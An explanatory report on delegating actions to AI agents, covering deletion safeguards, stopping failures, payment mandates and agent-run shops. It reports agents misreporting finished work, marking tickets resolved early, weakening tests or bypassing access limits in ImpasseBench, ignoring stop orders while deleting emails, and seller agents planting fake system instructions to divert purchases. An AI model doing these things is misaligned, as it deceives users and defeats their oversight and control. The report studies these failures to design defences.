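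People can regret delegating an action even when the agent was authorized to take it. In a task to draft and send an email, one student admitted having told the agent to send it but still wanted a chance to review it first: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." On reflection, the student wanted the final say over what was sent and to whom.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students were reacting to an action that they couldn't undo and that another person would see. The students didn't react this way to the highest-stakes task, checking which file to submit for a grade, but in that task the agent only recommended a file. The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so its quality may explain some of the discomfort.

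### Four remedies and what they cost

The next table gives a judgment of what each remedy would have achieved, based on the two best-documented deletions. None of these studies compared the remedies in an experiment.

| Remedy | PocketOS | The 48,218 files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the target exactly | Little help, since nobody had requested a deletion | No help, since the folder was right and its links led elsewhere | Someone has to find the exact name |
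| Limit the credential to one resource | Prevents the loss if the token can't delete the production volume | Prevents it if the agent's account can't change the live files | More setting up, and work that stops when the limit is too tight |
| Make deletion reversible | Live service still goes down, but the data soon comes back | The developer restores the files | Storage, and data that lingers when it should be gone |
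| Confirm with a description of the target | Prevents the loss if the person sees "production" and refuses | Prevents it if the person sees the file count | Delay, and a person has to be available |

Naming the target helps most when the agent would otherwise have to guess it. "Cancel job 4127" leaves the agent much less room for error than "cancel my job". But people often delegate the choice of target because finding it is the tedious part. Someone who asks an agent to remove duplicate photos can't list the duplicates without doing the job first.

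A narrow credential doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Its main drawback is that somebody has to create a separate token for each job and replace it when the job changes. Pochampally and colleagues warn that if permissions become too complicated, users may settle for ones that are far too loose or too strict. Railway now also offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user pick the permitted projects. An agent with access to two projects can still act on the wrong one, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

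Reversible deletion is the most forgiving remedy because it works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. But if an agent deletes one wrong customer record, the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks. The delay can also be a problem when someone legitimately wants to erase something at once, such as a customer's personal data. Reversible deletion doesn't help with a sent email or a leaked password, which the agent can't take back.

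Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is the weaker option, because an agent can type too, unless the request goes through a channel the agent can't use. The request should also make clear what would be deleted. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which few people would recognise as their live database. Software has to look up what the string refers to and how much data is there, because a model writing the description may repeat its own mistake and ask for permission to delete a staging volume.

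Requiring confirmation everywhere would break the unattended scripts that many of Railway's customers use to deploy software, and people approve requests less carefully when they get many of them. Previews slow an agent down and may be impractical when each step depends on the result of the last. The students were much more willing to let the agent search files and plan a schedule without asking than to let it send an email, which suggests requiring confirmation only for some actions, such as sending email.

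## Agents that decide when to start and when to stop

Many agents now start work when nobody is present, because a schedule, an event or the agent's own choice has replaced the user's prompt. In those cases, nobody is there to check an email before the agent sends it.

### Starting without a request

A Claude Code user can save a task as a "routine", which Anthropic runs on its own servers. A routine can start at a set time, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a code repository, such as a proposed change. It runs without approval prompts. By default, OpenClaw's "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention.

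In both products a person sets the schedule or the event. Claude Code's loop command, which repeats a prompt while a session stays open, can also let Claude choose the timing. If the user doesn't give an interval, Claude picks the next delay, between one minute and one hour, based on the last run. It can also end the loop when it judges that the task is complete. Anthropic makes every loop expire after seven days so that a forgotten one can't run forever, but it could still run 168 times at the longest delay or about 10,000 times at the shortest.

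Even a fixed schedule leaves some of the timing to the agent. If a refund agent runs at 3 a.m. and finds an angry complaint, it still has to choose whether to pay immediately or leave the complaint for the staff.

### Experiments on when to step in

Most experiments on agents that decide when to start have used programming assistants that offer help unasked. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students wrote three small programs, each with a different assistant. One mostly waited for a request. Another also stepped in by itself, and a third did the same but displayed a cursor and a status message to show what it was working on.

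Students rated how disruptive each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 7. The assistant that waited averaged 1.56, the one that stepped in averaged 4.61, and the one that also showed its activity averaged 3.78. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students took about 19 seconds to understand and deal with each response when the assistant took the initiative, compared with 35 seconds when it didn't, but they didn't finish the programs significantly faster.

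The two assistants stepped in 398 times. Students took up the help in 53% of cases, ignored or missed it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. They responded most often just after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). The assistants' worst guess was that 30 seconds without activity meant a student had attention to spare. Students said they were often thinking hard during these pauses.

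Pu and colleagues conclude that assistants should step in at natural breaks. They also conclude that students were most often disrupted while writing code, but the rate of disruption per interaction there was slightly below average, because writing code accounted for about 18 of 55 disruptions and 38% of all interactions. Debugging stands out as a good time to step in, with only 4 disruptions in roughly 265 interactions.

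Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work, during which the assistant offered help 229 times. Developers opened 52% of the offers that came after a commit, when a programmer records a finished change. The other offers came in the middle of a task. Developers opened 46% of those made because a prompt was vague. After declining an AI edit, they opened 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%.

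The clearest contrast is with the declined edits, but timing may not explain it. Someone who has just turned down the assistant's work may not want more of it at any time. The offers also differed in content, since the assistant reviewed finished code after a commit and proposed alternatives after a declined edit. Developers who opened an offer didn't necessarily accept it, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

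How often an assistant makes suggestions matters, as well as when it makes them. *Need Help?* (2024) randomly assigned 65 students to different versions of an assistant. Of those given a version that waited 20 seconds between suggestions, 90% preferred it to an ordinary chatbot, compared with 47% of those given a version that waited 5 seconds. The faster version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and lacked some of the guiding prompts, so the shorter wait may not explain the whole difference. Students passed more tests with either version than with the chatbot, even though fewer than half preferred the faster one.

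How often an agent intervenes is a poor predictor of whether people will accept it. *HALO* (2026) compared pairs of models at the same points in the same tasks. Between two Qwen models, the one that intervened 27 percentage points more often was 14 points more acceptable, but between two Gemini models, the one that intervened 29 points more often was 15 points less acceptable.

People also disagree about how much they want an agent to intervene. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), when the quality of the work was the same, participants chose the agent that matched their preference in 88.3% of comparisons. After an agent got this wrong, average trust fell from 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants thought the agent's next intervention was appropriate.

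A cleaner test of timing would show people the same suggestions at different moments. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes something close to this, a comparison of three assistants. One shows every issue at once, one waits for an idle period, and one estimates how disruptive an interruption would be. The paper also warns that findings about interruptions may not apply to messages people read later, such as an agent's report on its overnight work. Acting at the wrong moment can do more harm than an unwanted suggestion, which wastes a few seconds, because the agent may already have paid a refund.

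### Four stopping failures

An agent can keep running without making progress, stop too early, falsely report success, or ignore an order to stop. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The best evidence on how often users encounter these failures comes from MANDATE, the list of 23 failure types in *Babysitting AI Agents*, which researchers at Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech published in October 2026. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those that described a failure, which yielded 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. The next table matches the four stopping failures to the nearest MANDATE types.

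| Failure | In the refund shop | Nearest type in MANDATE | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on | The agent keeps retrying a payment system that is down | Unbounded or idle execution | 15.4% |
| Stopping early | It ends the run after 12 of 40 complaints | Premature termination | 4.5% |
| False success | It reports 40 refunds when three of them failed | Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% |
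| Ignoring a halt | It keeps paying after staff tell it to stop | None of its own, but ignoring an explicit instruction is close | 13.0% |

Running on was the most often reported of the 23 types. One Cursor user wrote that the agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

Reddit posts are a poor measure of how common a failure is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one scenarios for five of the failure types. Of the 17 people who rated unbounded or idle execution, 11 had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among such users could be from about 40% to over 80%. The order of the failures in the survey bore no relation to their order on Reddit, so the percentages in the table describe what people complain about, not how likely each failure is.

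Few researchers have studied unbounded or idle execution in agents. The team looked for signs of an established field, such as benchmarks, surveys and workshops, but found only three papers on reducing the problem. None of them tested agents working on behalf of a user. Researchers also use different names for the problem, including "agent loops", "infinite agentic loops" and "semantic livelock". The team acknowledges that its search may have missed some work.

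A 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues already included agents that don't recognise when to stop and agents that stop too soon. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives testable definitions of both failures. An agent has failed to stop if it keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer, and it has stopped too soon if its last output doesn't meet the conditions for ending.

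### Running on when the task is impossible

That definition of a missed stop doesn't cover an agent that can never reach a final answer. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench, a benchmark for this case. They took 102 programming repairs that an agent could normally complete and added obstacles, some of which only a person could remove. In one repair, the agent has to fix a file in a folder that it has no permission to change.

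For each obstacle, Chen and colleagues defined what an agent would have to see to know that it needed help. In the folder example, the agent must have an edit refused and then either check who owns the folder or try to change its permissions and be refused. They then counted the agent's actions after that point, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

When an obstacle needed outside help, the agents had enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit. In about 4% of runs, the agent also tried something unsafe, such as getting around an access restriction or weakening the tests, always after it had enough evidence that it needed help.

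The agents could already end a run by submitting their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for escalating to a person and told the agents to use it for problems they couldn't fix. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe attempt after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The table shows the effect on each model when it needed outside help.

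| Model | Change in runs that reached the limit, in percentage points | Change in tool calls after the evidence | Runs in which it escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −73.3 | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −64.6 | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −40.0 | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −36.6 | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.6 | −0.9 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −0.2 | −4.2 | 49.4% |
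| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | −6.8 | 90.8% |

The last four could improve only slightly on the first measure, because they rarely or never reached the limit even without the tool. The two Qwen models usually ended by submitting unverified work, which was an acceptable way to stop.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions that came with it. Telling the agents that it was acceptable to hand the work over may have been enough. Either way, a small change to the scaffold removed most of the persistence, so it was not a fixed trait of the models.

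The change also made a few agents give up too soon. Some obstacles cleared by themselves after two failed attempts, and in ten runs with such obstacles the agent escalated without repairing anything. Nine of the ten runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable obstacles fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the tool, so the researchers added software that detected a telling pattern of errors and then prompted the model to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed help. This time the researchers removed the obstacle whenever the model escalated, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

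An agent that stops at the right time may still explain its work poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra, which judged the agents' requests for help, found that nearly all of them identified the obstacle, but 35.7% didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. The judge couldn't see which model wrote each request, but it rated its own model's requests highest, so the ranking of models by quality may be biased.

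### Early stops and false reports

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to carry out a research project. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis but no experiment, and said it was ready for the next instruction. Pausing there would have been reasonable in a chat, but nobody was waiting to reply in this run, so the project ended.

A false report is harder to notice. One Reddit user in the MANDATE data found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged while reporting that it had updated them all. Surveyed users rated premature termination among the least serious failures, perhaps partly because they can see it has happened. These users generally considered a failure more serious if they expected it to be hard to notice.

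Automatic status displays don't necessarily show whether an agent completed its task. A Claude Code routine gets a green status if the session started and exited without an infrastructure fault. Anthropic warns that the task may still have failed, and that users have to open the run and read what Claude did to find out.

### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but this time it started deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, and described running to her Mac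 mini to stop it.

TechBriefly reported the loss of more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent tried to delete them. The database also reports that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens long conversations and can also erase a "don't push" instruction in Claude Code. Her main inbox may have been big enough to trigger compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

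Yue's explanation is plausible but not certain. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reported that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued, because her messages telling it to stop were new. A message can stop an agent only if the scaffold delivers it in time and the model obeys it, and her account doesn't establish which of these failed. Stopping the program on the computer doesn't require either condition.

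*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes six ways an attempt to stop an agent can fail, and two apply here. An agent can act faster than the person responsible can react, and the person best placed to stop it may not have the necessary access. Escalators solve the access problem with a red button that anyone nearby can press. But people who are able to stop something may still not do it. When an aircraft's approach to landing is unstable, pilots are supposed to abandon it and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

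### Taking the decision away from the agent

The simplest way to withhold the stopping decision from an agent is to end its run after a set number of turns, minutes or dollars. This limit is stronger when the scaffold does the counting than when a model does. For example, Claude Code has a goal command that keeps Claude working until a condition holds, and Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". A model then judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached 20 turns, and the count restarts if the user closes the session and resumes it.

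Users can pay to exceed some limits. Claude Code caps the number of routines an account can start each day, but an organisation that has switched on usage credits can pay for runs beyond the cap.

A limit ends the run whether or not the work is done, so deployers may also want something other than the agent to judge completion. Claude Code's goal command uses a second, smaller model for this. After each turn, that model reads the conversation and judges whether the completion condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, Claude starts another turn. The second model can't run commands or open files, so it can confirm that tests passed only if Claude ran them and the results appear in the conversation.

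Users who want a firmer check can have a script decide instead. For long tasks in Codex, OpenAI advises naming one objective, one stopping condition and the commands or files that prove progress. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) goes further by separating proposing to stop from permission to stop. The agent submits evidence that the work is complete, and a program with fixed rules compares it with the task's requirements and a record of events that the agent can't alter.

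All of these checks depend on the stopping condition someone wrote. If the shop tells its agent to continue until the queue is empty, a script can count the remaining complaints, but the agent can also empty the queue by closing complaints it hasn't dealt with. Another Reddit user in the MANDATE data reported a similar problem at their company, which measured a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A condition such as "Every closed complaint has a refund confirmed by the payment system or a refusal signed by staff" would be much harder to satisfy falsely.

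A completion check can also worsen the problem of agents running too long, because the agent resumes work whenever the check finds the goal unmet. Claude Code stops if several turns in a row pass without any tool use. That catches an agent that only produces text, but the stuck agents in ImpasseBench kept calling tools. Stopping them would require either a checker that recognises the task is impossible or a limit on turns.

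Limits and completion checks don't help someone who sees a mistake and wants the agent to stop immediately. The shop also needs a way to halt the agent from outside its process, such as ending the program or cancelling the refund tool's credential. Staff should know what each control does. For example, when a Claude Code loop is waiting in a background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the user but leaves the loop running. The user has to press Esc first to end the loop.

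A sudden halt has its own risk. If the agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the next run may pay the customer again. A halt also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and the same is true of a kill switch on a stock exchange.

### Why a spending limit doesn't limit the damage

Suppose the shop gives its agent $5 per run and each model call costs two cents, so the agent can make up to 250 calls. Here are three ways a run could go wrong.

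| What goes wrong | Calls | Cost of the run | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system is down and the agent keeps retrying | 250 | $5.00 | None beyond the cost |
| The agent sends a $60 refund to the wrong customer with every call | 250 | $5.00 | $15,000 |
| The agent's first command deletes the whole queue of complaints | 1 | $0.02 | Every open complaint |

The limit works well in the first run, where the wasted calls are the only harm. In the second, it eventually stops the agent, but the damage is 3,000 times the limit. Cutting the budget to $1 would reduce the loss to $3,000 but also end many legitimate runs before they finished. In the third run, no workable budget would help, because the harmful action costs no more than any other.

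A time limit has the same weakness. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one request in nine seconds. The shop has to protect its money by capping the refunds themselves, and it has to give the agent a tool that can't delete the queue.

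## Agents that buy and sell: price, payee and spending limit

Payment companies have started to build spending caps into the payment itself, so that a merchant or card provider can refuse a purchase the buyer never permitted. Google announced one such scheme, a set of technical rules called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. More than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Eco, a payments company, says version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups are developing it into a standard.

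### What the buyer signs

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that show any later tampering. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, authorising one finalised order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for an agent that buys a pair of shoes while the user is away. The purchase takes six steps:

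1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. In the sample, they allow one pair of a particular shoe in a women's size 9, from one named merchant, for at most $200, within an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows these terms to the user. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the merchant signs an order with the item and the price.
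4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key, which the open mandates identify.
5. The credential provider, which holds the user's card details, checks the payee and the amount against the open payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate and requests the money. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.

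A user who is present can skip the open mandates and approve the finished order directly. Either way, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do the checking, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

Users can also sign a list of acceptable items, a range of payment dates and, for repeat purchases, a frequency and a total budget. AP2 therefore supports caps on both single payments and total spending. Its documentation defines the single-payment cap in cents but gives a sample budget of 1000.00 without mentioning cents. A developer who entered a $200 budget as 20000, assuming cents, might authorise $20,000.

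The agent writes the limits, so the user has to read them carefully before approving. Some wishes are hard to express as limits. One request in the documentation is for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The user can easily sign a $1,000 limit, but none of the constraints AP2 has defined so far can express "near the main stage". Developers can add new constraints, and a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

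### A token for one checkout

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, the agent gets a single-use token that stands in for the buyer's card. The sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* lets one merchant charge the token up to $100, for one checkout session, before a stated time. Adyen, a payment processor, requires all of these limits. The merchant remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks (reversals through the card issuer), according to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*.

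European payment law is stricter than either scheme about what the buyer must know. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, a person who authenticates an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee.

| | AP2 with the buyer away | Agentic Commerce Protocol token | EU authentication code |
|---|---|---|---|
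| Payee | Any merchant on the buyer's list | One merchant | One payee |
| Amount | Anything within a range, with an optional total budget | Anything up to a maximum | One exact amount |
| Items | Any on the buyer's list | The contents of one checkout session | Not covered |
| Uses | One, unless the buyer allows more | One | One |

A buyer can easily satisfy the EU rule by approving a finished order, but one who signs "up to $200, from either of these two merchants" has not seen an exact amount or a single payee. The regulation lets a cardholder authenticate a sum for the merchant to hold before the final bill is known, as happens at hotels. That provision might allow a price cap, but it does not clearly allow a choice of merchants.

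Processors' support for agent payments is also incomplete. Worldpay limits its version of the token to guest card payments and does not offer it with 3-D Secure, a common way to authenticate cardholders online.

### An agent that ran a shop

These schemes can stop an agent from paying too much or paying a stranger, but they don't make it good at business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tested an agent's business skills in 2025 by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, limited order sizes only by advising the agent that the shop had room for about 30 of each product and that it should not order far more than that.

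The shop lost money. The agent gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items, and Anthropic's employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect a customer's money before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Quotes became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. A person still had to approve every purchase, because Anthropic deliberately gave the agent no way to pay.

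After that, very few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic counts the procedure among its most effective changes, and it probably helped, since an agent that looks up an item's cost is less likely to sell below it. How much it helped is unknown, because the model, the tools and the instructions also changed, employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, and nobody ran the new model without the procedure.

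Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which gave up all of the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount would. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times that many. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive.

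The agents gave fewer discounts and more refunds because both could still choose how to be generous. A shop with a refund agent could run into the same problem if it capped refunds but let the agent issue store credit. A cap per customer should cover everything of value that the agent can give away.

Some bad deals were too small for any sensible spending limit to prevent. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the chief executive proposed 400 pounds for $260. Both agents were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

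### Real shops and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. An agent called Luna chooses the products and prices at a boutique in San Francisco. Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

A café in Stockholm gave its agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and let it hire staff and order supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May, about a month after opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Setup costs may explain much of the spending, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas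 had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the text the model can take in at once. If so, a smaller budget would have limited the waste without improving the orders. Having the software show Mona a stock list before every order would address the cause more directly.

The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

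Newer models haven't solved the problem. On 30 November, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing. Many sound businesses would also lose money in their first three days, so the test favours an agent that barely spends, as the slot machine favoured a model that didn't bet.

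### Taking the first offer

An agent that shops for someone has to decide when it has seen enough offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this at Microsoft in a simulated market. Buyers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each buyer's agent had to find a business that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

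Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Agents accepted the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The 60% figure came from GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most and accepted the third proposal 13.3% of the time in the same condition. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. In a market of such buyers, a business would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

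More choice also led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers (the value of what they got, minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. When the agents instead received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This suggests that a short list of good merchants could help the agent choose as well as protect against fraud, if someone competent draws it up.

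Some sellers' agents tried to manipulate the buyers with descriptions that contained invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or fake system instructions to choose their business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative seller. A payment cap would not have blocked those purchases if the seller was on the permitted list and charged less than the cap.

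Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation very well but compared offers badly, which shows that these are separate skills. An agent that takes the first offer stops searching too early. A deployer could take the decision of when to stop away from the agent by disabling the payment tool until three offers have arrived. Bansal and colleagues did not test this safeguard, and all of their models date from 2025 or earlier.

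### Bargaining with a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent knew the list price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the list price and an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

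Some buyer agents agreed to pay more than their budget. The rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with OpenAI's o3 at 2.73%. This happened only when the budget was below the list price. The budget existed only in the prompt, so a payment mandate with the same limit would have blocked all of these purchases.

When the budget was generous, several models had the opposite problem and paid more than the list price, often after the seller had asked what they could spend. Their instructions were not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it anyway, and the seller then raised the price towards it. A mandate would have allowed these purchases, because they stayed within the limit. AP2 keeps the price limit out of the checkout mandate that the merchant sees, but the agent drafts both mandates, so it knows the limit and could still reveal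 it in conversation.

Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weaker bargaining. Part of the gap is automatic, though, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within budget. Still, a user who sets a high cap "just in case" may pay more as a result, and could avoid this by telling the agent a lower figure than the one in the mandate.

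Agents can also haggle too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark. They captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay.

Unlike most of these experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods that people owned. For a week, agents for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold the employees' belongings without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

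Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A user with a weak agent may keep overpaying because every purchase looks reasonable and stays within the spending limit.

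Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

### A valid purchase that is still a bad one

One agent in Project Deal bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. Suppose he had used AP2 and signed an open mandate for one snowboard from a list of three models, for at most $200, from either of two merchants, by Sunday night. On Friday, the agent takes the first offer and pays $199. The price, merchant, item and date are all within the mandate, so every check passes, even though the other merchant sells the same board for $160, this one doesn't accept returns, and the user already owns an identical board.

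| Parameter | What the signed limit guarantees | What still depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | He pays no more than $200 | Whether $199 is a good price |
| Target: payee | The money goes to one of two merchants | Which merchant offers better terms |
| Target: item | He gets one board from the list | Whether the right boards are on the list |
| Timing | The agent buys by Sunday night | Whether to wait for a sale |
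| Revision | The agent may not use another open mandate unless the first order fails | What to try after a failure |
| Stopping rule | The agent's authority ends on Sunday | How many offers to compare before buying |
| Goal | Nothing | Whether he needs a snowboard |

Tighter limits could have prevented some of this. With a cap of $170, the agent would have had to find the $160 offer or buy nothing. But the user would have needed to know that $170 was realistic, which would have meant doing some of the shopping himself. If both merchants had charged $180, the cap would have blocked a purchase he was willing to make.

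The merchant's signed order in AP2's sample records a 30-day return policy. AP2 has not yet defined a constraint that lets the buyer require such a policy, but a developer could add one.

No such limit could have prevented the larger mistake, which was buying a board when the user already had one, because neither the merchant nor the card provider can know what he owns. Not buying a board would have saved him $199, compared with $39 for finding the cheaper one. The agent might have caught the mistake if it had access to his past purchases, and he would almost certainly have noticed it if the agent had shown him the finished order and asked him to sign it.

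The mandates could even make it harder for him to get his money back. AP2 keeps them as evidence for disputes, and here they would show that he had approved the board, the merchant and the price limit.
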